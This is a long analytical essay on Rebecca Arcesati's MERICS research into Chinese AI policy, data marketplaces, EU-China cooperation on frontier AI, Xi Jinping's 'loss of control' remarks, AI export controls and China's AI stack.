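# Rebecca Arcesati's analysis of Chinese technology and AI governance at MERICS

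## Who Rebecca Arcesati is and what the work covers

Rebecca Arcesati studies Chinese technology policy at the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank with a second office in Brussels, where she is based. She covers China's AI and data strategies, its digital policy, Europe's research and innovation ties with China, and the technology rivalry between China and the United States. According to MERICS's *Experts* page, she and Antonia Hmaidi, a semiconductor specialist, co-lead the institute's science, technology and innovation programme. Arcesati was still a lead analyst in September 2024, when MERICS (2024) announced a new research project on Chinese technology in which she would cover AI regulation.

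MERICS's profile of Rebecca Arcesati lists a first degree in language mediation from Milan, a master's in international studies from Turin and an LL.M. in China Studies from Peking University. Before MERICS, according to ChinaFile, she helped Italian start-ups grow in China and worked as a research assistant in the China office of UN Women. Her language degree is probably the most relevant to the work covered here, because much of it depends on what a Chinese phrase means in an official text. Some of the engineering expertise comes from colleagues such as Wendy Chang, a computer scientist who co-wrote Arcesati's longer reports on the technology itself.

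Much of this work concerns AI and relies on a few terms, including *AI stack*, the set of layers an AI system rests on. Chips do the arithmetic at the bottom. Software frameworks, which engineers use to build and train models, sit above the chips, followed by the models and then the applications people use. The distinction between layers matters because a country can be strong in one and dependent in another. For example, a Chinese company may train a very good model on American chips, so American export controls can still affect the company. A July 2025 MERICS report by Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi covers China's position from chips to language models.

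A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it acquires in training. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. The developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. Open-weight models fall short of open source in the strict sense, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model one year may be ordinary the next.

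Two aims of Chinese policy recur throughout Arcesati's work. *Self-reliance* means making critical technology without depending on foreign suppliers, and *diffusion* means spreading AI into ordinary use across industry, science and government. The two can conflict, because a hospital or factory that wants AI quickly will want the best chip available, which may be foreign.

### Reports, comments and essays

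MERICS's *Industrial Policy and Technology* page lists the institute's output on that topic from December 2021 to July 2026. Arcesati's name appears on ten entries marked as reports, twenty marked as comments and eight pieces for outside outlets, as well as on podcasts and newsletters. Arcesati's full output is larger, because the page covers only one topic and a limited period. For example, it omits an earlier 2021 report on AI ethics and an essay on Chinese data marketplaces, written for the Canadian think tank CIGI and listed on MERICS's *Digital China* page.

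Arcesati wrote three of the ten reports alone. The first, from March 2022, is about Chinese e-government technology abroad during the Covid-19 pandemic. The second is *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization* (2024), a policy brief that MERICS published with the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. The third is Arcesati (2026), in *EU*, a chapter for the European Think Tank Network on China that describes how cooperation with China on innovation "no longer goes uncontested" in Europe. The other seven reports have two to five authors each and cover topics including data management, supply chains, satellite internet, robots and the AI stack. One of them is the collection that contains the EU chapter. Outsiders can rarely tell who found what in a joint report, so its conclusions belong to the whole group.

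The comments are short and usually start from one event, such as a speech by Xi Jinping, a call for research proposals or a Chinese antitrust probe into Google. Twelve of the twenty are Arcesati's alone, so they are the better place to look for her own judgement. The comments are also early interpretations, often written within days or weeks of the event, and some will be out of date.

Arcesati's essays for other institutions tend to focus more on proposals. The clearest example is "A pragmatic approach to EU-China cooperation on frontier AI governance", written for a December 2025 compendium by EU & China Think-Tank Exchanges (2025), a project that brings European and Chinese research institutes together. Arcesati has also written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington about how Chinese experts assess AI risks, and for Stanford's DigiChina project about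 Xi's appearance at the 2026 World AI Conference.

MERICS staff do appear before parliaments and commissions, but the records at hand do not confirm any formal testimony by Arcesati. The only testimony in MERICS's list is by Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau, who spoke on biotechnology to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in June 2025. The European Parliament's *China's influence in the EU and globally* (2025) lists Jacob Gunter on the programme of a hearing, and the House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) includes Grzegorz Stec, head of MERICS's Brussels office. Arcesati may have briefed officials in private, as think-tank analysts commonly do.

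### MERICS, its money and the Chinese sanctions

According to MERICS's *Advisory board* page, Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, was the institute's sole funder from 2013 to 2018, after which MERICS began to seek other funding as well. The foundation provided 52.6 percent of the 2024 budget of just under 4 million euros and has promised 12 million euros for 2024 to 2028, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. In 2024 the German government added a yearly grant of 500,000 euros for the institute as a whole. At the end of that year, 56 organisations and companies, 24 of them from the private sector, were paying members and together contributed about 240,000 euros.

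According to the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), the foundation gave a little over 2.1 million euros in 2025. The German Foreign Office gave up to 470,000 euros, the German research ministry up to 170,000, the British Foreign Office up to 160,000 and the European Commission up to 50,000. Part of the British money paid for a confidential project, so MERICS does not publish everything it finds. The register also lists six people who present the institute's findings directly to politicians and officials, including Hmaidi but not Arcesati.

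Two of these funders supported projects that Arcesati worked on. The research ministry pays for the China Tech Observatory, a three-year project worth about 460,000 euros that MERICS launched in September 2024 to follow Chinese progress in AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and other fields. Arcesati covered the regulation of AI and of information and communications technology for the project. The Foreign Office supported *AI Entanglements* (Arcesati, Chang and colleagues, 2023), a report on collaboration between Europe and China on AI.

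MERICS maintains that clients, partners and members have no influence on its strategy or results, and no single member pays enough to have much leverage. Government funding seems more likely to affect which questions researchers ask. At the launch of the observatory, Bettina Stark-Watzinger, then Germany's research minister, welcomed it as a way to judge the risks of working with China and to protect German and European interests. Researchers on a project with that purpose will look for risks, and they will probably find some that researchers studying, say, the benefits of joint medical research would have passed over. One good safeguard for readers is that most of the underlying Chinese documents are public.

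On 22 March 2021, the day the European Union sanctioned Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, China's foreign ministry announced sanctions on ten people and four institutions in Europe, including MERICS. MERICS rejected the allegations and expressed regret. The sanctions banned their targets from entering Chinese territory, according to the European Parliament's *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*.

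An unofficial Chinese delegation that included a former ambassador later met MERICS on a visit to Europe. Lo reported in *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'* that the talks were understood to have touched on rolling back the sanctions. The visit coincided with an EU decision to extend its own sanctions. In 2025 China lifted the measures against members of the European Parliament, but Agence Europe, in *Beijing lifts sanctions against four MEPs*, expected academics and civil society organisations to remain under them.

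The sanctions most obviously hinder fieldwork. Analysts who cannot count on entering China cannot readily visit laboratories or talk informally with officials there, and Chinese colleagues may hesitate to answer emails from a sanctioned institution. Nobody outside MERICS can easily measure how large the effect is. The sanctions are also only part of the problem, since MERICS noted in 2024 that researchers in general were finding it harder to get information from China. Some contact continues. The chapter of the 2025 compendium that includes Arcesati's essay opens with a paper by the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing.

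### From party slogan to binding rule

Because the analysis relies so heavily on documents, it helps to know who writes them. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) sets policy direction, and the state carries it out. At the top is the Politburo, roughly two dozen senior party leaders under Xi Jinping. In its meetings and study sessions, it sets priorities and often the exact phrases that everyone below it then repeats, but it does not write technical rules.

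The State Council is the central government's cabinet, under the premier. It turns priorities into national plans. The best-known plan in this field is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, which CSIS testimony to a US commission cites in arguing that China's leaders see AI as a foundation of economic and military power. Under the State Council, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research programmes, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles factories, telecoms and much of the software sector. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main regulator of online content and data. It is both a party office and a state agency, which partly explains why Chinese rules for chatbots cover political speech and data security together.

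A slogan usually starts in a leader's speech or a party document and may be only four characters long. The State Council then issues a plan or an "opinion" that sets goals for it and assigns tasks to ministries. Ministries and provinces follow with their own plans and funding. Technical committees of officials, companies and universities draft standards that specify what a product must do or how to test it. Finally, a regulator may issue "measures", which bind companies and carry penalties.

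The order is not fixed. Many slogans never get past the planning stage, and a binding rule can come out before the standard that makes it workable, or at the same time. In March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued measures that made labels on AI-generated content compulsory but gave little detail on how to make them. A mandatory national standard, released alongside the measures, specified what the labels should look like.

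In practice, two documents with almost the same wording can therefore have very different force. A State Council opinion in favour of "safe" AI commits officials to work towards that goal, while the Cyberspace Administration can use a measure to take an app off the market.

### The evidence and what it can bear

Arcesati's method centers on close reading of party and state documents. For example, *controllability* (可控), a common term in Chinese AI policy, can mean that the party keeps political control over what a system puts out, that the system is secure against attack, or that China can build it without foreign parts. A European reader who sees "controllable AI" in translation may well take it for a promise about *loss of control* (失控), the danger that AI systems act in ways people did not intend and cannot stop. That reading is sometimes right, but the only way to tell is to check which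 body issued the text, what surrounds the word, and how the same body used it before.

In her 2024 brief, *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, Arcesati is equally careful about self-reliance. She gives the party's phrase in Chinese (自立自强, which she renders as "self-reliance and self-improvement") and points out that the goal is an old one. By then, American technology giants had cut back or stopped AI research in China, and the British chip start-up Graphcore had pulled out because of US export controls. She argues that such developments prompted the leadership to stand firm on goals it already had. This is a more careful claim than the common one that export controls created the drive for self-reliance, and it depends on knowing the older documents.

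Official texts are evidence of what leaders want, or at least of what they want officials to hear, but they cannot show whether plans were carried out. Provincial governments copy the central government's language because it is prudent, so a local AI plan full of the right phrases may have no budget.

Standards and funding calls are somewhat closer to practice. Drafting a standard requires defining terms that a speech can leave vague, and the list of drafters shows which companies took part. A call for research proposals shows what the state is prepared to pay for before any results exist, which is why Arcesati devoted a comment in March 2026 to one such call and its AI priorities. But many standards are voluntary, so publication does not prove that companies follow them. Funding for a topic is also poor evidence of progress in it, because states often fund areas where they are weak.

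Interviews can reveal things that no document records, such as how strictly an official applies a rule or why a company moved its laboratory. Arcesati's colleagues used them in a series of reports on foreign companies in China. For the first two reports, they surveyed and interviewed members of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China. The last, *The trade-offs of innovating in China in times of global technology rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025), drew on a two-day conference in Berlin with company representatives and industry associations. Meeting in Berlin is one way for researchers barred from China to hold such conversations. The chamber's members are a selective sample because companies that have already left China do not belong to it. Those that stayed have reasons to defend the decision, and outsiders can seldom check what an unnamed manager told a researcher.

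Publication data, the last source, are quantitative, unlike the others. Databases of scientific papers record each author's institution, so a researcher can count how often European and Chinese laboratories publish together and identify partners with ties to the Chinese military, as a MERICS study of joint AI papers did. Such a count shows that two groups worked together, but not whether a useful technique passed from one to the other or whether an army now uses it. The data also lag behind the research by a year or more and miss whatever companies or ministries keep secret, a share that may be growing. In a March 2025 MERICS comment on the increasing secrecy of Chinese science and technology, Hmaidi argued that this secrecy was making the country's progress harder to decipher.

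## How China makes rules for AI and online platforms

In 2021 China had many ethical principles for AI but very little law specific to it. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, Arcesati's MERICS study published that year, centres on three documents. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology, published fifteen Beijing AI Principles on how to research, use and govern the technology. The ministry followed in 2019 with eight Governance Principles, including fairness, respect for privacy, and "safety and controllability". An alliance of universities and companies under a government think tank issued the third document, the Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline.

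Arcesati's main correction to the usual account is that companies and academics helped Beijing write these texts. The ministry's seven-member committee on AI governance included executives from the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition company Megvii. Academics such as Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped draft several of the key documents. The public had some influence too. In 2019 one person sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its facial recognition entry system and won. That August, users of the face-swapping app ZAO protested about its handling of their data. Regulators told the parent company to correct the problem, and soon afterwards required online services to label audio and video made with deep learning. Arcesati gives no comparable example of the public restraining the police.

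Like "controllability", other terms in the Governance Principles need careful reading. Arcesati does not take the mention of human rights as an endorsement of liberal values, and she reads "societal security" as stability on the party's terms. She also suggests that talk of harmony between people and machines may reflect a wish to prepare the public for more monitoring. That reading is more speculative, since Zeng derives the idea of harmony from traditional Chinese philosophy.

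Few companies had turned their ethics codes into procedures. Megvii was an exception on paper, with an ethics committee that could investigate complaints and advise the board, but one foreign expert publicly listed as a member said he had never joined.

### Hospitals, cars and the police

The gap between principle and practice varied widely between sectors. Healthcare had the most rules, with about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria. Regulators treated medical AI as medical equipment and tested it for safety and data security. This approach misses bias, where a system serves some patient groups worse because its training data represent them poorly. Hospital ethics committees could not make up for this because they had no authority over the technology firms that built most of the systems. In several provinces, they also had no one who understood AI.

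Fatal accidents in China and abroad had made the safety of self-driving vehicles a public issue. The government's industrial planner lowered its market-share targets for self-driving vehicles in February 2020, while regulators worked on road-testing rules and technical standards. Baidu, the government's chosen champion in the field, helped write specifications for information security and researched attacks that could fool a car's software.

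The principles counted for least in police work. In Xinjiang, where the authorities held at least a million Muslims in detention camps, they used AI to help monitor Uighurs and other minorities. Several video surveillance projects elsewhere in China required software that could pick out Uighur faces. MERICS links Megvii, SenseTime, Yitu and CloudWalk to developing such software. At about the same time, Megvii had an ethics committee and a seat on the ministry's governance committee.

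Arcesati argues that the party sees no contradiction between its statements on AI ethics and its use of AI for surveillance, though this looks like hypocrisy to a European reader. In her account, the party ranks national security and social stability above privacy, transparency and individual rights, and claims to be the only legitimate representative of the collective. If it classes a minority as a terrorist threat, it can use AI against that minority and still sincerely want AI not to harm the majority. This argument explains how officials can be sincere about ethics and helps predict which rules they will pass. It doesn't justify the surveillance, and it holds only if the party alone decides who counts as a threat. The "conflicting incentives" of the title are mostly those of companies, which have a reputation to protect but little power to refuse the state, often a major client.

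### Strict rules for companies, loose ones for the state

According to Arcesati, China's data laws restrict how companies collect personal information but leave the government almost free to gather and use it for policing. The draft Personal Information Protection Law also covered state bodies, but it let officials claim exceptions for national security or the public interest.

The best-known case is the ride-hailing company Didi. *Better Governance to Unleash the Value of Data* (He and Arcesati, 2023) recounts how the authorities opened a cybersecurity review in July 2021, after Didi had rushed to list its shares in New York. A year later they fined it 8 billion yuan, about 1.2 billion dollars, for collecting personal data excessively and illegally. Many observers thought the authorities were really worried that American regulators might obtain sensitive information. The authorities also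 made Ant Group, Jack Ma's financial technology company, share its consumer credit data with a joint venture partly owned by the central bank. Both companies had reportedly resisted earlier requests to give the government such data. The fine against Didi probably protected users to some extent, but it is hard to separate from a dispute over who gets to see the data.

State bodies do not necessarily protect data better. In July 2022 a hacker offered to sell what he said were the Shanghai police's records on a billion people for ten bitcoins.

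China's rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which video or product a user sees next, took effect in March 2022. They let users switch off personalised recommendations, and platforms that can sway public opinion must file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. They also cover algorithms that assign orders and shifts to delivery riders and other gig workers. Arcesati has rightly described the rules both as a response to a harm that Europeans also worry about and as part of the party's long effort to curate what people read.

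An older MERICS study, *Chinas digitale Plattformökonomie* (Arcesati, Holzmann and colleagues, 2020), examined a different sort of platform, the industrial kind that connects factory machines and shares production data. It drew on interviews with and feedback from 25 experts. According to the English summary, *China's digital platform economy*, China imported almost 80 percent of its high-end sensors and over 90 percent of its high-end industrial software. The seven authors expected cybersecurity and data regulation to be the main difficulty for foreign companies. That forecast held up well. By the end of 2023, Arcesati and Groenewegen-Lau were describing intrusive party-state control over data transfers inside China and across its borders. The 2020 study also named unclear data ownership as an obstacle, which Beijing has since tried to get round by building marketplaces for data.

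### Marketplaces for data

The Chinese Communist Party classes data as a "factor of production", alongside land, labour, capital and technology. In her 2022 comment *China activates data in the national interest*, Arcesati calls the resulting approach industrial policy for data. Officials believe that companies and ministries leave data unused, and that an unsupervised market will neither move data to where they are useful nor keep them secure. According to MERICS, Arcesati published a CIGI essay on the subject in November 2024.

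A data exchange is a platform where organisations buy and sell data products, such as traffic information and company credit ratings. Local governments opened dozens of exchanges from 2014, but companies had little reason to trade valuable data there, and most exchanges had almost no trading. A second wave of exchanges began in 2021 in Beijing, Shanghai and other large cities, under firmer guidance from the central government.

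He and Arcesati describe three problems that the new exchanges have to solve. The law does not settle who owns data, so policymakers have instead granted rights to process, use and sell data products. Datasets are also hard to price because their value depends on how they are used, and the central government has been testing pricing methods with selected exchanges. The third problem is trust, because buyers need to see data to judge them, but a seller who shows them the data has already given it away. In response, the exchanges use outside firms to certify buyers and sellers and check that products comply with the law. The Shanghai exchange also lets buyers query some datasets without taking a copy.

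The researchers found that most exchanges had state owners, and that most active buyers and sellers were state enterprises or companies with strong government connections. Officials sometimes arranged the deals themselves. Arcesati and He conclude only that the role of the market "is yet to be determined". They relied on public sources such as product lists, which are better evidence of what is offered than of what is bought, and they could easily have missed private companies that trade data directly. In 2022, before the experiments had finished, the central government issued the "Data Twenty Articles", as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) calls them, which laid the groundwork for national rules on data property rights, exchange and the division of revenue.

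### Frontier AI between Europe and China

In her December 2025 essay on frontier AI, published in di Carlo's *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), Arcesati considers what Europe could usefully discuss with China and goes through four areas of risk.

Great-power competition comes first because it makes the other areas worse. Washington and Beijing each fear that restraint would give the other an advantage, so neither follows its own scientists' recommendations. The second area, harmful manipulation, covers hacking and disinformation. Europe has little to discuss with China here beyond its complaints, since several EU member states have attributed cyberattacks to the Chinese government. Arcesati makes an exception for AI that could help terrorists or other non-state groups build weapons of mass destruction, because even rivals have reason to prevent this. She argues that neither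 side has adequate tools to address loss of control, because European law concentrates on applications and Chinese research on AI safety had not yet produced binding standards. The last area, societal harm, ranges from biased algorithms to unemployment and worries people in both Europe and China.

Arcesati's example of a regulatory gap is DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025. Security firms found R1 easy to manipulate, but it fell below the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Arcesati writes that R1's "size" was below the threshold, but the Act bases the threshold on training compute and sets it at a total of 10^25 arithmetic operations.

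A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word. For each one, every active parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it.) DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model. According to the company's technical report on V3, the model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

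6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. To reach the threshold, the further training that turned V3 into R1 would have had to use twice as much compute as training V3 did, which is very unlikely. Arcesati's conclusion is therefore right, although the word "size" is misleading, because the same formula would give about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold, if all 671 billion parameters had been active. The example also shows a weakness in the rule, because developers who train more efficiently can build a stronger model without crossing the threshold.

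Arcesati acknowledges that under the Act, the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. It is also not obvious that R1 deserved the label. The tests she cites measured how easily users could get around the model's safeguards, which matters most when a model can do something very dangerous without them.

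### How much cooperation

Arcesati sees two challenges for any cooperation between the EU and China. The first is that they judge risk and regulate differently. The EU passes broad laws that cover many uses of AI, while China writes separate rules for particular technologies and relies heavily on technical standards. She partly blames Brussels, where a shortage of China expertise and misconceptions about Chinese surveillance helped make almost any engagement taboo. The second challenge is that joint work on testing models could give Chinese partners techniques with military uses or reveal weaknesses in systems that Europeans rely on.

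She sets two opportunities against these. First, the Chinese debate about risk has become more sophisticated. For example, a non-binding framework from September 2025 lists loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a risk. Second, European and Chinese scientists already meet through a network of Track 2 dialogues, which are informal talks between influential people outside government.

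Arcesati makes three modest recommendations to European governments. They should give expert exchanges visible political support, build up their own knowledge of Chinese AI systems, and limit talks with China to low-risk topics, such as emergency preparedness or best practice in risk assessment. The second is the strongest, since it would be useful even if China refused to talk. The first faces a problem Arcesati acknowledges, which is that these exchanges rarely influence policy. Her low-risk topics also include frameworks for testing models, which is close to the joint testing she warns about. Officials would need to decide in advance which testing methods they could share without also revealing vulnerabilities.

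Others, including Tom Abram, want to go further, as the title of Abram, Sandvall and colleagues' interview *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* makes clear. Its foreword lists technical safety and content labelling as areas where Europe and China might converge, and individual rights and state authority as areas where they diverge. Labelling looks like the easier place to start, because China already requires labels on AI-generated content and the AI Act also imposes transparency duties.

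The Center for China and Globalization (CCG) makes a much broader case than Arcesati does in the same compendium. It starts from TikTok and argues that opaque algorithms are a problem on every large platform, so governments undermine their own rules when they single out a company for its nationality. CCG proposes common audit standards for algorithms, a permanent international council on digital cooperation, and "trusted data corridors", in which countries accept each other's data protection if the safeguards have an equivalent effect.

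CCG is right that a rule about opaque algorithms should apply to American and Chinese companies alike. The data corridors are less convincing because equivalent protection would have to include protection from the state, which Arcesati finds missing in Chinese law. An audit could show how TikTok handles data, but it could not stop Chinese security agencies from demanding that data. Her narrower agenda avoids this problem because emergency planning does not require either side to trust the other's courts.

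### "Loss of control" in Shanghai

Seven months later, Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, Arcesati singles out the term "loss of control". Chinese leaders had long called for AI to be controllable, but this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had used the term in January, at a closed Politburo session on future technologies in general. The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), does not contain the phrase, but in it Xi calls for AI to remain "always under human control".

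Arcesati nevertheless doubts that Xi was talking about alignment risk, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers never intended. The best evidence that he might have been is his distinction between "inherent and secondary risks", since an inherent risk could be a flaw in a model's design. As evidence against this, she cites an essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal. The essay presents human control more broadly, as preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A society could lose those by relying too much on a system that works exactly as intended.

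Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives more weight to the passage's position in the speech. Leaders used to mention safety near the end of their speeches, in a brief list with other topics, but Xi gave it a prominent place. Lu thinks this changed because Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones, so risks that once seemed remote now concern China directly, and a country that wants to lead has to address them. She leaves open whether the shift is opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing of models before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish as a result, even though Xi repeated his support for open source.

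The three readings are compatible, because a government can tighten its rules without having decided which danger it fears most. Later evidence weakens Arcesati's doubt a little. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang (2026) report that the foreign ministry dismissed a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow AI development as "fearmongering". But in conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community told them of growing concern about frontier risks. These people advise the leadership and their worries may well reach it, but those worries do not show what Xi meant in July.

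Xi also used the conference to present the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new international body based in Shanghai. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. Schaefer sees this as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get poorer countries to use Chinese technology. She finds the offer more attractive than China's earlier attempts at such organisations, but wants to see a broader range of countries join before she is convinced.

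### Export controls: safety or leakage?

In July, the press was reporting possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models. Arcesati ended her comment that month unsure whether the motive was concern about alignment or fear of losing know-how. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published draft additions to China's catalogue of controlled technology exports, which partly answered her question. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, and 23 of the 40 concern AI.

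The journalist Rong Zhihui gives the fullest account of the AI items (荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). Some items address dangerous uses. The draft bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Most of the other items protect assets. The ban also covers models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents for defence, critical infrastructure and central government work. The restrictions cover the core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

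The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and the same as in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. That order used it to decide which developers had to report safety tests, while the Chinese draft uses it to decide which technology needs permission to leave the country. A top-ten ranking is a sensible measure of commercial and strategic value but an odd measure of danger, since it depends on how good the competition is.

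The exemptions also suggest that loss of control is not the government's main fear. The controls exclude technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, as well as ordinary use of Chinese models abroad through apps or programming interfaces. By Rong's reading, they cover Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 but not the open versions of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, although both of these have more than 2 trillion parameters. A government that mainly feared loss of control would worry at least as much about the open models, since nobody can recall them. One could reply that export law cannot retrieve what is already public, but nothing in Rong's account would make a developer test a model before publishing it.

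Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least 2 billion dollars. Beijing prohibited the sale in April 2026. The draft would cover such cases because it treats a change of corporate control involving a foreign party as an export. *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, also openly cites national security and the protection of core technologies as motives.

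On Arcesati's question, this evidence suggests that Beijing is mostly worried about leakage and less about misuse by hackers. It shows no sign of concern about alignment. The draft may still be revised, but an interim rule already requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax have done so without difficulty, according to 上游新闻's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a report on a Chongqing news site. The pre-release testing that Schaefer predicted would be much better evidence that Beijing fears the models themselves.

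## How China builds AI and spreads it through the economy

Chinese AI companies developed with American chips and software and some American venture capital. Arcesati's 2024 brief, *China's AI Development Model in an Era of Technological Deglobalization*, describes how Beijing has responded as those ties weaken. Beijing is building a national network for computing power, organising companies and laboratories to develop large models together, and looking for partners outside the United States.

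The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, launched the network in 2021 to link data centres across the country. A related plan moves more data processing to the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. Peng Cheng Lab, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded in 2018, leads one part of the network with Huawei. Gao Wen, the lab's director, wants computing power to work like electricity, so that customers can pay for it online without caring where it comes from. The system also combines different kinds of chips, which helps developers who cannot buy enough of the best ones. Computing power is harder to share over long distances than electricity, though, because chips that train a single model have to exchange results constantly, and distance slows the exchange.

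By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning AI computing centres, and Arcesati warned of fragmented and wasteful investment. A year later she and two colleagues cited an estimate that up to 80 percent of newly built computing resources were unused.

Xi has revived the old "whole-of-nation" approach, in which the state sets a technical goal and brings companies, universities and laboratories together to reach it. In July 2023, for example, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and three other companies took on developing national standards for large language models under Shanghai AI Lab. Arcesati doubted that competitors would share their resources with smaller firms, and saw a tension between state direction and market-led innovation. DeepSeek's rise with little help from the state has since given her doubt some support.

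Arcesati argues that China would suffer more from losing access to foreign research and software than from losing foreign money. European investors took part in 3.7 percent of investment deals in Chinese AI companies between 2017 and 2022, and US investors in 17 percent between 2015 and 2021. Chinese developers relied much more heavily on American software frameworks than on foreign investment, and many built their models on Meta's LLaMA. She expected them to seek more partners in Europe but saw no substitute for the American AI industry.

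### Why state support is heaviest at the bottom

In July 2025, Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi examined each layer of the AI stack in MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*. They found that the state gives chips the most support, leaves frameworks largely to big technology companies, and gives models a favourable environment but less direct funding. Chip factories are extremely expensive, so private investors are less likely to build them without help. Foreign governments can also block shipments of chips or chipmaking machines, but they cannot easily take back open-source software that anyone may copy. Model developers needed less help because they could learn from published research, and because American and Chinese restrictions kept foreign competitors out of the Chinese market.

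China's main chip fund, the "Big Fund", put 139 billion yuan into its first phase from 2014 and 204 billion into its second. A third phase of 340 billion followed in 2024. The results were mixed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a prominent beneficiary, collapsed, while SMIC became the only Chinese company able to make advanced 7-nanometre chips.

In 2025 China had more trouble manufacturing AI chips than designing them. Several Chinese companies could design a respectable AI chip, but they all competed for limited manufacturing capacity at SMIC, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of it. US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so it redesigned its 910 chip for SMIC. The new version, the 910B, had fewer processing cores on a larger piece of silicon, which suggests production trouble. Its successor, the 910C, is two 910Bs in one package. China also could not yet make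 high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough for an AI chip to run without long waits, and Huawei had reportedly stockpiled it from South Korea.

Software widened the gap. Most developers write AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips takes time and money. Moore Threads, a smaller Chinese designer, offers a translation layer that lets CUDA programs run on its chips, though less efficiently. Huawei built its own alternative, CANN, but its chips still crashed at random and developers hesitated to switch. Nvidia sold more than a million H20 chips in China in 2024, while Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, even though Huawei's were cheaper.

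Official encouragement counted for little with AI frameworks, which users were free to choose. Huawei hosts its framework, MindSpore, on Gitee, a government-backed Chinese code-sharing site. A search there returned 684 results for MindSpore and more than 10,000 each for PyTorch and TensorFlow, which both came from American companies. Search results are a crude measure because they include abandoned projects, but on a Chinese site they should if anything favour the Chinese product. Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, did better, especially in industry. Huawei hedged by joining the PyTorch Foundation and adapting the American frameworks to its own chips.

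At the top of the stack, local governments gave start-ups vouchers that typically covered 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs. Shenzhen, the most generous, budgeted a total of up to 500 million yuan a year. In March 2025, five Chinese models ranked in the top 20 of Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare anonymous answers, and DeepSeek's R1 came sixth.

Running a model for millions of users is a separate problem. When the Chinese benchmark SuperCLUE tested 18 platforms that offered R1 in February 2025, many responded slowly, cut answers short or gave none. The two best platforms were American. Because every platform offered the same model, this is probably the best evidence in the study that a weakness in chips limits the layers above.

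### Capital, talent and data

American investors, once important to Chinese AI companies, have pulled back. US venture investment in China as a whole fell from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to MERICS. Domestic and Gulf investors filled part of the gap, and in January 2025 the state launched an AI fund of 60 billion yuan. Experienced investors privately warned the researchers that state capital could make the sector less efficient.

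The outlook for talent was much better. In 2022 a quarter of the world's elite AI scientists had undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities, and more of them were choosing to work in China. But China still reported a shortage of AI workers, and some DeepSeek employees were reportedly under travel restrictions, which could hurt a field that depends on international contact.

Chinese companies had rich datasets for facial recognition and other computer vision, but developers of language models complained of poor-quality data and even shortages. The common belief that China has an unlimited supply of data is therefore only partly true. The data marketplaces that Arcesati has studied are one attempt to fix these problems.

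### Chips and models in late 2026

The United States loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and began to consider applications to export the H200, an Nvidia chip more than six times as powerful as the H20. In MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, Chang reported that the Chinese government had let Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent order about 400,000 H200s while steering smaller companies towards Chinese chips. She called the purchases a reality check for China's chip ambitions.

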